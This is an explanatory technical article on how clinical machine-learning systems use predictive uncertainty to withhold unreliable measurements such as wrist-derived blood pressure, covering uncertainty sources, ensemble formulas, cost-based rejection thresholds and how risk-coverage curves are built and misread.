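# Using predictive uncertainty to reject unreliable clinical measurements: whether error rises with uncertainty and how it is checked

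## Unusable signals and the uncertainty a model reports

Clinical machine-learning systems estimate quantities such as blood pressure, cardiac output or heart rhythm from the signals of sensors on or inside the body. Movement and poor contact often ruin those signals, but the model still produces an estimate. Some systems therefore attach a predictive uncertainty to each estimate, a number for how far off it may be, and withhold the estimate when that number is too high. This practice, called rejection or abstention, protects patients only if most of the withheld estimates are wrong.

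A blood-pressure watch shines light into the wrist and records the photoplethysmogram (PPG), an optical trace of the blood volume, which rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software estimates blood pressure from the shape and timing of the pulses. When the wearer hurries upstairs, the swinging of the arm turns much of the trace into noise, and the software can either show a reading anyway or show none.

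*Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* (Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrist device that uses motion sensors to classify each moment as rest, light movement or vigorous movement, and suspends its estimates during vigorous movement. Seventy-eight patients under treatment for high blood pressure wore it for a day alongside an ordinary arm cuff. The researchers compared a strict rule, which accepted only moments when the wrist had been still for ten seconds, with a looser rule that also accepted light movement. Over 24 hours, estimates agreed slightly less well with the cuff under the strict rule than under the looser one. For systolic pressure, the intraclass correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.917 under the strict rule and 0.938 under the looser one, and the average estimate was 1.14 mmHg and 0.25 mmHg below the cuff's, respectively.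 The strict rule gave better agreement only during sleep.

A likely explanation is that blood pressure is higher when people are up and moving, so a rule that keeps only still moments discards true high readings along with noisy ones. The differences are small, though, and some of the authors work for Arblet, the device's maker. The study compares averages rather than single readings, and it cannot show how wrong estimates during vigorous movement would have been, because the device made none.

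Park, Zheng and Lee (2025), in *A PPG Signal Dataset Collected in Semi-Naturalistic Settings Using Galaxy Watch*, recorded wrist PPG from healthy volunteers in their twenties, with a chest-worn heart monitor as the reference, and computed heart rates from the raw optical signal. While the volunteers sat still, both sources gave 78 beats per minute. While they jogged, the wrist signal gave about 98 and the chest monitor 134, even after noise filtering. While they ran, the figures were 95 and 154. This kind of error is dangerous because 95 is an ordinary heart rate, and nobody who saw it on a screen would have reason to doubt it.

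Arblet's device uses its motion sensors and checks on the signal to determine whether a measurement is usable, without the model that estimates the pressure. That model could instead supply the warning through its own uncertainty, which requires understanding what can go wrong with the signals and where a model's uncertainty comes from.

### The signals and how they fail

PPG came into clinical use in the 1980s with the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a patient's finger, and has since spread to watches and rings (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*). The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) published 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*.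 Up to two cardiologists labelled each ECG, so the reference measurement is an expert's judgement. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

The arterial pressure waveform is recorded invasively, with a catheter that tracks the pressure inside an artery through every beat, typically during surgery or in intensive care. It often serves as the reference. Bench and colleagues, for instance, took their "true" systolic and diastolic pressures from such waveforms in surgical patients. However, the waveform also has measurement errors.

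Motion is the most common problem for wrist-worn sensors. It shifts the sensor against the skin and adds noise. Charlton, Marozas and colleagues (2025) note in *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist* that this noise spreads over a broad band of frequencies that overlaps the band of the pulse, so a filter that removes the noise also removes part of the pulse signal. Photoplethysmography (PPG) signals can also be poor when the wearer is still. In 499 people measured at rest, Charlton and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.6 decibels lying down, 13.7 sitting with the hand in the lap and 9.0 standing with the arm hanging. Signal power relative to noise was therefore roughly nine times as high lying down as standing.

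Electrode signals fail in other ways. An electrode can work loose, leaving the trace flat or full of interference. The voltage can exceed the recorder's range, which cuts off the peaks (clipping). The whole trace can also wander slowly up and down while the heartbeats stay more or less intact (baseline drift). *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a 2026 review of wearable monitoring, also lists muscle noise, power-line interference, and the dry electrodes of consumer devices, which make poorer contact than the gelled ones used in hospitals.

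Conventional instruments already give no reading when the signal is unusable. *HEART-Watch*, a 2026 collection of smartwatch recordings, contains no blood pressures taken while volunteers walked, because the arm cuff stops a reading as soon as it detects motion.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty by its source. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reviewed 53 papers and found that the definitions in them were often incomplete. They define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever would remain if the model were the best possible function, learned from unlimited data. A disconnected ECG lead causes this kind of uncertainty because the information is gone, and neither a better model nor a better cardiologist can recover it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from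 not knowing that best function, because the training data were too few or too uniform, or because the model has the wrong form. An ECG classifier trained on recordings from one hospital's machines has epistemic uncertainty when it receives recordings from another manufacturer's machines, and more varied training data would reduce it.

On these definitions, a bad signal can cause either kind of uncertainty. Clipping causes aleatoric uncertainty because it destroys part of the signal, while baseline drift causes epistemic uncertainty because a good enough model could still find the heartbeat. Preprocessing can shift uncertainty from one kind to the other. An aggressive filter that removes the drift and some of the heartbeat makes the function easier to learn, which lowers epistemic uncertainty, but the lost information raises aleatoric uncertainty.

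Even a perfectly clean signal can have aleatoric uncertainty. Arblet's algorithm relies partly on how fast the pulse travels along the artery. The pulse travels faster in stiffer arteries, and arteries stiffen as blood pressure rises, but some arteries are also stiffer than others at the same pressure. A stiff artery at low pressure and a supple one at high pressure can therefore produce the same speed, and no amount of training data would make it possible to tell them apart from speed alone.

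Van Gorp and colleagues, writing about the scoring of sleep recordings, proposed responding differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. They would record again or gather other information when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and have a clinician read the recording when epistemic uncertainty is high. This scheme requires measuring the two kinds separately, and de Jong and colleagues judge it infeasible at present for classification, in which a model chooses among categories such as heart rhythms. They base this judgment on three pieces of work. Mucsányi and colleagues observed that estimates of the two kinds rank recordings in nearly the same order. Wimmer and colleagues argued from theory that current methods cannot predict the epistemic part when aleatoric uncertainty is high. De Jong's own group then found this interference in experiments across several datasets, methods and measures.

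On its own, the correlation is weaker evidence than the theoretical argument or the experiments, because noisy recordings may well be unfamiliar too, and the two estimates should then agree. The review's systematic search covers only work from before 2024, so a newer method may do better than the ones it describes.

### Where the number comes from

A standard network that estimates blood pressure outputs one value. The simplest way to obtain an uncertainty is to add a second output, so that for a signal x the network gives a mean μ(x), which serves as the estimate, and a variance σ²(x). The difficulty is that nobody can label a recording with its true variance. Training gets round this with a loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

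loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

Here y is the reference measurement. The second term is the squared error divided by the variance, so a large error adds less to the loss if the network has also predicted a large variance. The first term increases with the variance, which discourages the network from predicting a large variance for every input. Suppose the estimate is wrong by 10 mmHg. With a predicted standard deviation of 5 mmHg the loss is 3.61, with 10 it is 2.80, and with 20 it is 3.12. The loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the error. In this example, predicting too little uncertainty raises the loss more than predicting too much.

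The network cannot predict each individual error, so over many recordings σ² settles near the average squared error on similar signals. σ² therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The loss does not constrain σ² for a signal unlike anything in the training data, so the network may output a small value.

Two common methods try to fill that gap by measuring how much the estimate depends on chance variation in training. One, Monte Carlo dropout, builds on dropout, a standard training technique in which the software switches off a random selection of the network's nodes at each step. Dropout normally stops once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same recording through the network many times, each time with different nodes missing. The spread of the resulting estimates is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A network that already used dropout needs no retraining,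 but each recording requires many passes, and de Jong and colleagues warn that a hundredfold increase in computation may rule the method out for continuous ECG or EEG monitoring.

A deep ensemble is a cruder method but a better one, according to the review's reading of the evidence. Engineers train several networks of the same design on the same data, from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but their estimates vary where the data leave it open, because each network fills the gap differently. Most of the extra computation is in training, since five networks take five times the work to train, while each new recording needs only five passes.

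When every member of the ensemble also predicts a variance, the two kinds of uncertainty combine by addition. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, use this formula for blood pressure from PPG, with K = 5 members:

total variance = average of the σₖ² + average of the (μₖ − μ̄)²

where μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance from member k, and μ̄ is the average of the five means and also the ensemble's estimate. The first part is the average predicted variance (aleatoric), the second the variance of the predicted means (epistemic). The following table works the sum for two invented recordings of systolic pressure. Each member predicts the same standard deviation for both, so that only the disagreement differs.

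| Member | Predicted standard deviation (mmHg) | Predicted variance | Mean, recording A (mmHg) | Mean, recording B (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 120 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 124 | 118 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 128 | 124 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 122 | 131 |
| 5 | 12 | 144 | 126 | 143 |
| Average | | 109.2 | 124 | 124 |

For recording A, the five means differ from their average by −4, 0, 4, −2 and 2, and the squares of these differences average 8. The total variance is 109.2 + 8 = 117.2, which gives a standard deviation of 10.8 mmHg. For recording B, the differences are −20, −6, 0, 7 and 19, their squares average 169.2, the total variance is 278.4 and the standard deviation is 16.7 mmHg. Both recordings yield the same estimate, 124 mmHg, so a device that displayed only the estimate would present them as equally good. In recording A, disagreement among the members makes up only about 7% of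 the total variance. Because variances add and standard deviations do not, this disagreement has little effect on the total standard deviation until it approaches the size of the noise the members predict.

In classification, the output is a probability for each category, which already expresses uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues complain of a widespread belief that ordinary networks give no measure of it. The usual summary is the entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the categories. It is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when the categories are equally likely. A seizure classifier that gives epilepsy a probability of 0.97 has an entropy of 0.13 (with natural logarithms). At 0.55 the entropy is 0.69, close to the maximum for two categories. However, a single network's probabilities tend to be overconfident, and they leave out epistemic uncertainty. Averaging the probabilities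 over an ensemble or over dropout passes before taking the entropy captures some of it.

One can also try to split the entropy of the averaged prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The average of the ensemble members' own entropies serves as the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which information theorists call mutual information, as the epistemic part. Suppose two members both give epilepsy a probability of 0.5, while in another pair one member gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. Both pairs average 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. In the first pair, each prediction is itself uncertain, so the aleatoric part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0. In the second, each prediction is nearly certain but the two conflict, so the aleatoric part is only 0.06 and the epistemic part is 0.63.

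De Jong and colleagues describe how aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can mix when members' disagreement is measured in probabilities. A classifier first computes unbounded scores, then converts them to values between 0 and 1. If two members' scores for epilepsy over no epilepsy are −1 and 1, their probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. A cleaner recording might raise both scores by 4, which would change the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.99. The scores would still differ by the same amount, but the difference in probability would be less than a tenth of what it was. The drop in aleatoric uncertainty would therefore look like a drop in epistemic uncertainty. The review suggests measuring the variance of the scores instead, which would give a more independent measure of epistemic uncertainty.

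A mean and a variance describe a bell curve, but the true distribution may have a different shape. If a pulse could come from a stiff artery at low pressure or a supple one at high pressure, two separate ranges of pressure may be plausible, and the mean may fall between them, where few values are plausible. Some methods therefore output a full posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible values given the signal. Neural posterior estimation, for example, learns this distribution from simulated examples. To decide whether to show an estimate, a system must still reduce the distribution to a single number, such as its standard deviation or the width of the interval that holds 95% of the probability.

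### The rejection rule

Whatever the method, the system withholds an estimate if its uncertainty u(x) is greater than a chosen threshold τ, and shows it otherwise. With a threshold of 12 mmHg, the ensemble above would show 124 mmHg for recording A and leave a blank for recording B. A lower threshold reduces coverage, the share of measurements for which the system gives an estimate. Rejection is the most common use of uncertainty in the papers that de Jong and colleagues reviewed.

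The rule does not record why u(x) was high, so the same blank result can have different causes. One patient may have a loose electrode, while another has a clean recording of a difficult rhythm, such as one on the border between two diagnoses or one that was rare in the training data. A nurse can press the loose electrode down and record again. Repeating the recording for the second patient will most likely give a signal that is just as clean and a prediction that is just as uncertain, so that patient needs a cardiologist or a different test. A signal-quality filter can catch the loose electrode but is not designed to reject the difficult rhythm, because it checks the recording and not the diagnosis. A model's total uncertainty may catch both, but because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in classification, a nurse cannot rely on it to distinguish between the two patients.

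Difficult cases are not rare among the recordings that existing devices decline to interpret. *Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch* (2025) reports that Mannhart and colleagues tested five consumer ECG devices and got inconclusive results from 15% to 26% of recordings, depending on the device. These devices follow their makers' own rules, which may not involve a model's uncertainty. Low-quality data accounted for only 13% of the inconclusive results. The heart rate was slow in 20% and fast in 8%, which are findings about the patient, not faults in the recording. The researchers could not identify a specific cause for the remaining 59%.

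## When error should rise with uncertainty

If a model's posterior distribution is correct, its average error provably rises with its uncertainty. The posterior is correct if, among many patients with the same signal, true blood pressures are distributed as the posterior describes.

Let y be the true pressure, m(x) the mean of the posterior distribution given the signal x, and v(x) its variance. If the software shows some estimate a, the expected squared error given the signal is

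E[(y − a)² | x] = v(x) + (m(x) − a)²

The error y − a of an estimate a equals (y − m(x)) + (m(x) − a), where m(x) is the posterior mean of y given the recording x. When this sum is squared and averaged over the posterior, the first term gives the posterior variance v(x), and the cross term is zero because y − m(x) averages zero. The expected squared error is therefore v(x) + (m(x) − a)², which equals the posterior variance when the estimate is the posterior mean. Recordings with a posterior standard deviation of 5 mmHg should then have a mean squared error of 25 mmHg², and recordings with 15 mmHg should have 225 mmHg². Withholding the estimates with the largest variance therefore lowers the average squared error of those that are kept.

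The average absolute error is easier to interpret because it is in mmHg, but it also depends on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The estimates in the two groups would then be wrong by 4 and 12 mmHg on average. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of uncertainty measures on chemical data, gives this formula.

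### Pure noise and the population average

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the distribution of pressures in the population before seeing the signal, and the likelihood is how probable that signal would be at each possible pressure. If the sensor has fallen off, the signal is equally probable at every pressure, so the posterior equals the prior. The estimate is then the population's average pressure, and its uncertainty is the spread of pressures in the population.

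Signals that are only partly ruined fall in between. Suppose that systolic pressure in the population follows a bell curve with a mean of 130 mmHg and a standard deviation of 20, and that the waveform yields a raw reading equal to the true pressure plus random noise of standard deviation s. A correct model gives the raw reading a weight of 400/(400 + s²), where 400 is the population variance, and gives the remaining weight to the population mean. The posterior variance is 400s²/(400 + s²). For a raw reading of 170 mmHg, the results are:

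| Noise in the raw reading (mmHg) | Weight on the reading | Estimate (mmHg) | Posterior standard deviation (mmHg) | Expected absolute error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 167.6 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 150.0 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 134.0 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| Pure noise | 0 | 130.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |

In this example, the uncertainty cannot exceed 20 mmHg, so a device with a rejection threshold of 25 mmHg would accept every recording, even one from a sensor that isn't attached to a patient.

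Suppose three patients have loose sensors and true pressures of 95, 131 and 175 mmHg. The model estimates 130 mmHg for each, with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, so the errors are 35, 1 and 45 mmHg. Rejecting all three estimates is correct, even though the second is nearly exact, because the model would have estimated 130 mmHg whatever that patient's pressure was. About 20% of patients in this population are within 5 mmHg of the mean, so a correct model that receives only noise will make many small errors when its uncertainty is highest.

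### Chow's rule

The same reasoning gives the best threshold once someone assigns losses to wrong and withheld answers. Ruggieri and Pugnana's 2025 survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classification. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a withheld answer a loss of c and a correct answer a loss of 0. If the most probable category has probability p, showing it has an average loss of 1 − p and withholding it has a loss of c. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p is greater than 1 − c.

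With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two categories, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so a system should always answer if the penalty for a blank is more than half the penalty for an error.

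In medicine, the two possible errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose that missing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is 50 times as harmful as withholding a result, and a false alarm is 5 times as harmful. If p is now the probability of atrial fibrillation, reporting it has an average harm of 5(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is above 0.8. Reporting its absence has an average harm of 50p, which is less than 1 only when p is below 0.02. Between those values, the system should withhold the result. No threshold on entropy can reproduce this rule, because entropy is the same for p and 1 − p. The system should withhold the result at p = 0.05, where entropy is 0.20, but report atrial fibrillation at p = 0.85, where entropy is higher, at 0.42.

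Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) derived a rule for withholding estimates of continuous quantities in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*. If the penalty is the squared error for an estimate and λ for a blank, the system should show the posterior mean when the variance is at most λ and withhold it otherwise. For a clinic that considers a blank as bad as a 12 mmHg error, λ is 144, so the system should withhold estimates whose standard deviation exceeds 12 mmHg.

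Their analysis also shows that wrongly showing or withholding an estimate increases the expected loss by the distance between the true variance and λ. With λ = 144, showing an estimate with a true standard deviation of 13 mmHg adds 169 − 144 = 25 to the loss compared with withholding it, whereas at 25 mmHg it adds 481. Misjudging recordings near the threshold therefore does little harm. If nobody can agree on λ, Denis and colleagues fix the share of recordings to reject and put the threshold at the corresponding percentile of the variances. This step requires only a batch of ordinary recordings, without reference measurements.

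A cost-based threshold works only if the uncertainties have the right size. A model that reports half the true standard deviation for every recording still ranks the recordings correctly, but with a threshold of 12 mmHg it would accept estimates whose true standard deviation is 20 mmHg. Doubling every uncertainty would fix this, but it would not help a model that ranks recordings wrongly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that the usual recalibration methods have the same limit, because they rescale confidence scores and rarely reorder them.

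### Bias and wrong models

Real models only approximate the posterior distribution. If the estimate differs from the true posterior mean, the term (m(x) − a)² in the first equation is positive and adds to the error, but the reported variance need not include it.

Suppose an algorithm reads 12 mmHg too low in patients with stiff arteries and reports a standard deviation of 6 mmHg for them, because their signals are clean. For other patients, whose signals are noisier, it is unbiased and correctly reports a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The root-mean-square error is √(36 + 144) = 13.4 mmHg in the first group and 10 mmHg in the second. Rejecting estimates with a reported standard deviation above 8 mmHg would therefore remove the group with the smaller error. If the bias were 12 mmHg in everybody, it would add 144 to the mean squared error of both groups, and the second group would still have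 the larger error. Bias therefore harms rejection most when it differs between patients.

Ensembles do not solve this problem, because their members can all be wrong in the same way. In *Position* (2025), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with two regions, one with a rapidly oscillating curve and little noise, the other with a simple curve and a lot of noise. In the oscillating region, the networks had not learned the curve but made similar predictions, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was too high there, because each network's predicted variance included the systematic error.

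This is partly reassuring for rejection, because a bias present in the training data can still raise the total uncertainty. A system that rejects on the total may therefore catch the bias, but one that rejects on the epistemic part alone would miss it. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes the more pessimistic reading of their work. It agrees that the disagreement in a calibrated model of this kind cannot contain the bias, but argues that such a model can still be trustworthy locally. The user would still have to establish that the model is calibrated for the patients in question.

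Bias that arises only after training does not affect the variance in this way. It can come from a wrong assumption about noise. For example, if the designers trained the model for the population in the table on readings with 5 mmHg of noise, but the wearer's movement has raised the noise to 20 mmHg, the model still gives the raw reading a weight of 0.94. It reports a standard deviation of 4.9 mmHg, but its root-mean-square error is 18.9 mmHg. A correct model would have had an error of 14.1 mmHg and reported a standard deviation to match. The estimate therefore reverts to the population average only if the model treats noise as noise. If the training data contained only random noise, the model may treat the regular swing of a runner's arm as a clean pulse.

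The prior can also be wrong. In a high blood pressure clinic where the mean is 155 mmHg and the standard deviation is still 20, pure noise still produces an estimate of 130 with a reported uncertainty of 20, but the root-mean-square error is √(25² + 20²) = 32 mmHg.

Error can fail to rise with uncertainty in models trained on simulated patients, because a simulator always simplifies the circulation. The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a simulator cannot reproduce reality, standard Bayesian inference still produces a narrower posterior distribution as data accumulate. The posterior narrows around the value that makes the simulations statistically closest to the data, which may not be the true value. A longer and cleaner recording then makes the model more confident without making it more accurate.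 For example, if one heartbeat leaves a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, a hundred beats with independent noise reduce it to about 1.5 mmHg, but they do not reduce a 10 mmHg error caused by a wrong assumption about arterial stiffness.

Neural networks are harder to predict. Kelly and colleagues generated 100 observations from a process with fluctuating volatility and fitted a model with constant noise, whose single parameter describes how far each random shock carries over to the next observation. The data showed no carry-over, so the sensible estimate was zero, which neural posterior estimation found. Neural likelihood estimation, a related method that learns the likelihood instead of the posterior, gave an estimate at the edge of the permitted range. The review concludes that it is difficult to know in advance how either method will behave. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian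 Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared neural posteriors with those from a slower standard sampling method. The two were nearly identical when the simulator was right but differed considerably when it was wrong. Testing on further simulations cannot reveal the problem, because good results there show only that the network has learned the simulator.

Error can fail to rise with uncertainty when signals are unlike anything in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which withholds predictions close to the boundary between categories, from novelty rejection, which withholds them when the input is far from the training data. A classifier's probabilities are suited only to ambiguity rejection. In a simple classifier, the score grows with distance from the boundary, so a strange recording far out on one side may receive a score of 8 where familiar ones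 receive 2. Its probability is then 0.9997 instead of 0.88, and its entropy is almost zero. Researchers have measured such failures at new hospitals and on new devices. In principle, the remedy is a separate check on how familiar the input is.

### How closely single errors can follow uncertainty

Even with a perfect model, error rises with uncertainty only on average, because each recording supplies one error drawn at random from a distribution whose width is the uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed and two recordings have correct standard deviations of 5 and 15 mmHg, the more uncertain estimate is still closer to the true value in about 20% of such pairs. For standard deviations of 10 and 12 mmHg, the figure is 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

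This puts a ceiling on the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error. For bell-shaped errors and perfect uncertainties it works out as

ρ = √(2/π) · k / √(k² + 1 − 2/π)

where k is the standard deviation of the uncertainties divided by their mean, a measure of how much the recordings differ in quality. If all are equally noisy, k is 0 and so is the correlation, though every uncertainty is exactly right. With k = 0.25 the correlation is 0.31, with k = 0.5 it is 0.51, and however large k becomes it cannot exceed √(2/π), or 0.80.

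Weather forecasters found this limit decades ago, when they tried to predict forecast errors from the spread within an ensemble of forecasts. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, report that the correlations between spread and error in a long list of studies generally stay below 0.6 to 0.7. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, report that spread is most informative when it is unusually large or small. This favours rejection, which acts on the most uncertain recordings and does not need to rank those with intermediate uncertainty.

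Rasmussen and colleagues found the same by simulation. When they drew errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations, the rank correlation between error and uncertainty was 0.55 over a wide range of standard deviations, but only 0.31 when the largest was three times the smallest. When they averaged 100 errors at each level of uncertainty, the correlation rose to 0.99.

A correlation of 0.3 may therefore come from an excellent model tested on recordings of similar quality, or from a poor one tested on a mixture of clean and ruined signals. Adding ruined signals to the test can raise the correlation without any change to the model. To tell these cases apart, Rasmussen and colleagues draw artificial errors from the model's own uncertainties and compute the correlation that would result if those uncertainties were right. For one model of a chemical property, the expected correlation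 was 0.19 and the observed one was 0.11. The gap between these values counts against the model, but the low correlation alone does not. However, *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* shows that the expected correlation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the errors, and advises against using it when a bell curve and a heavier-tailed curve give different answers.

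Errors in the reference measurement weaken the relation further. If an arm cuff has a random error of 8 mmHg, model estimates whose true errors have standard deviations of 5 and 15 mmHg will appear to have root-mean-square errors of 9.4 and 17 mmHg, so a threefold difference in accuracy will look less than twofold.

Individual cases can still be evidence of a problem, but only when the error is much larger than the reported uncertainty. An error of 1 mmHg at a reported standard deviation of 20 is unremarkable. An error of 20 mmHg at a reported standard deviation of 5 should occur about once in 16,000 recordings if the errors follow a bell curve. Several such errors among a few hundred patients therefore mean that the uncertainties, the assumed bell curve or the reference measurements are wrong.

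## How selective-prediction curves are built and read

A single error proves little about a model's uncertainty, so researchers test rejection on many measurements at once. They sort the measurements by predictive uncertainty, accept the least uncertain one, then the two least uncertain, and continue until they have accepted them all. At each step they compute the average error of the accepted measurements, which is the selective risk:

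selective risk at threshold τ = (sum of errors where uᵢ ≤ τ) / (number of measurements where uᵢ ≤ τ)

Here uᵢ is the uncertainty of measurement i. The error can be absolute, in mmHg, or squared. In classification, it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those shown. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

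The table shows how the curve is built for ten invented blood-pressure readings. The readings are sorted by the model's uncertainty in the second and third columns and by their true errors in the last two. Only an oracle, a system that knows the true errors, could sort them by error.

| Coverage | Next error, by uncertainty (mmHg) | Selective risk (mmHg) | Next error, by true size (mmHg) | Oracle's selective risk (mmHg) |
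|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 6 | 3.7 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 4.0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 8 | 4.8 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 7 | 5.2 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 9 | 5.7 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 6.0 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 30 | 8.7 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 100% | 12 | 9.0 | 30 | 9.0 |

With no rejection, the average error is 9.0 mmHg. Withholding the two most uncertain readings lowers it to 6.0, and withholding the most uncertain half of the readings lowers it to 4.8. One can also start from the error and look up the coverage. For example, a clinic that tolerates an average error of 6 mmHg could show 80% of these readings. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) takes this approach in a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra.

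Rejecting readings at random would leave an average error of 9.0 mmHg at every coverage, apart from chance variation, so the curve would be flat. A useful uncertainty estimate must give a curve below that line, and no curve can lie below the oracle's.

### The area under the curve

To compare models with one number, researchers take the area under the curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes it as the plain average of the selective risks at equal steps of coverage. For the ten readings this gives 5.15 mmHg, compared with 4.88 for the oracle and 9.0 for random rejection. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) instead joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, which would give 5.11 here. Areas from different papers are comparable only if they were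 computed the same way.

The model's area exceeds the oracle's by 0.27 mmHg, a difference known as the excess area. The model therefore achieves (9.0 − 5.15)/(9.0 − 4.88), or 93%, of the possible improvement over random rejection. Despite this high overall score, it performs poorly at high coverage. If the clinic can withhold only one reading in ten, the model withholds the one with the 12 mmHg error and shows the one with the 30 mmHg error. This lowers the average error from 9.0 to 8.7 mmHg, while the oracle would lower it to 6.7, so the model achieves only 14% of the possible reduction. At 80% coverage, it withholds both readings and achieves the full reduction.

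The comparison with an oracle also works at a single threshold. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a classifier that withheld 18 of 1,000 images. The error rate among the remaining images fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. An oracle that rejected 18 wrong answers would have reached 1.63%, so the rule achieved 65.5% of the possible reduction. But one threshold does not determine the whole curve. Alshamlan had not kept the probabilities for individual images, and calculates that this result is consistent with an underlying score that separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly or one that does so worse than chance.

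Even perfect uncertainty estimates would fall short of the oracle, because they give the expected size of an error rather than its actual size. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* therefore calls the oracle unreachable for continuous quantities. A fairer reference is the curve for artificial errors drawn from the model's own uncertainties, the method that Rasmussen and colleagues applied to correlations. This curve too depends strongly on the assumed shape of the error distribution when it shows average absolute error, but not when it shows root-mean-square error, which is a good reason to plot root-mean-square error for this comparison.

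The area also weights errors very unequally. The first reading is the whole of the first average and part of the next nine, while the last reading is a tenth of one average, so an error in first place adds 29 times as much to the area as the same error in last place. If the model had been most certain of the reading with the 30 mmHg error, and the order of the others had stayed the same, the area would have been 12.1 mmHg, which is worse than random rejection.

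Traub, Bungert and colleagues object to this weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They propose dividing the summed error of the accepted measurements by the number of all measurements. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place. Moving the 30 mmHg error to the front raises the area from 3.45 to 5.37 mmHg, whereas under the weighting they object to it raises the area from 5.15 to 12.1 mmHg. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, their measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them.

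The two versions suit different purposes. A nurse reading a monitor wants to know how wrong the displayed numbers tend to be, which is the selective risk. A hospital comparing systems may prefer to know how much error each lets through per measurement taken, which Traub and colleagues compute. For either purpose, the value at the coverage in use is more informative than an average over coverages nobody would choose.

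### Cumulative and binned error

Selective risk rises at every step in the table, but the errors do not. They fall from 6 to 5, from 8 to 7, from 9 to 8 and from 30 to 12. If r is the average of the first k errors and e is the next error, then

change in selective risk = (e − r) / (k + 1)

The curve therefore rises whenever the next reading's error exceeds the average error of those already accepted. The last reading's error of 12 is less than half that of the reading before it, but the curve still rises because the average so far is 8.7.

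In a large test, this can hide a real fault. Suppose that 500 readings, sorted from least to most uncertain into five groups of 100, have average errors of 4, 12, 11, 10 and 9.5 mmHg. The selective risk at the end of each group is 4, 8, 9, 9.25 and 9.3 mmHg. It rises with each group, even though the average error falls as uncertainty increases from the second group onwards. Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of the readings would lower the average error by 0.05 mmHg.

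*Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers* (Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2024) states that its model's error "monotonically increases with the predicted uncertainty". The evidence is a plot of the average error of all estimates with a standard deviation below a threshold. This average falls as the threshold decreases, which supports the paper's weaker claim that filtering out uncertain estimates improves accuracy. The plot does not establish a monotonic increase, because a cumulative average would look much the same if error levelled off, or even fell somewhat, among the most uncertain estimates.

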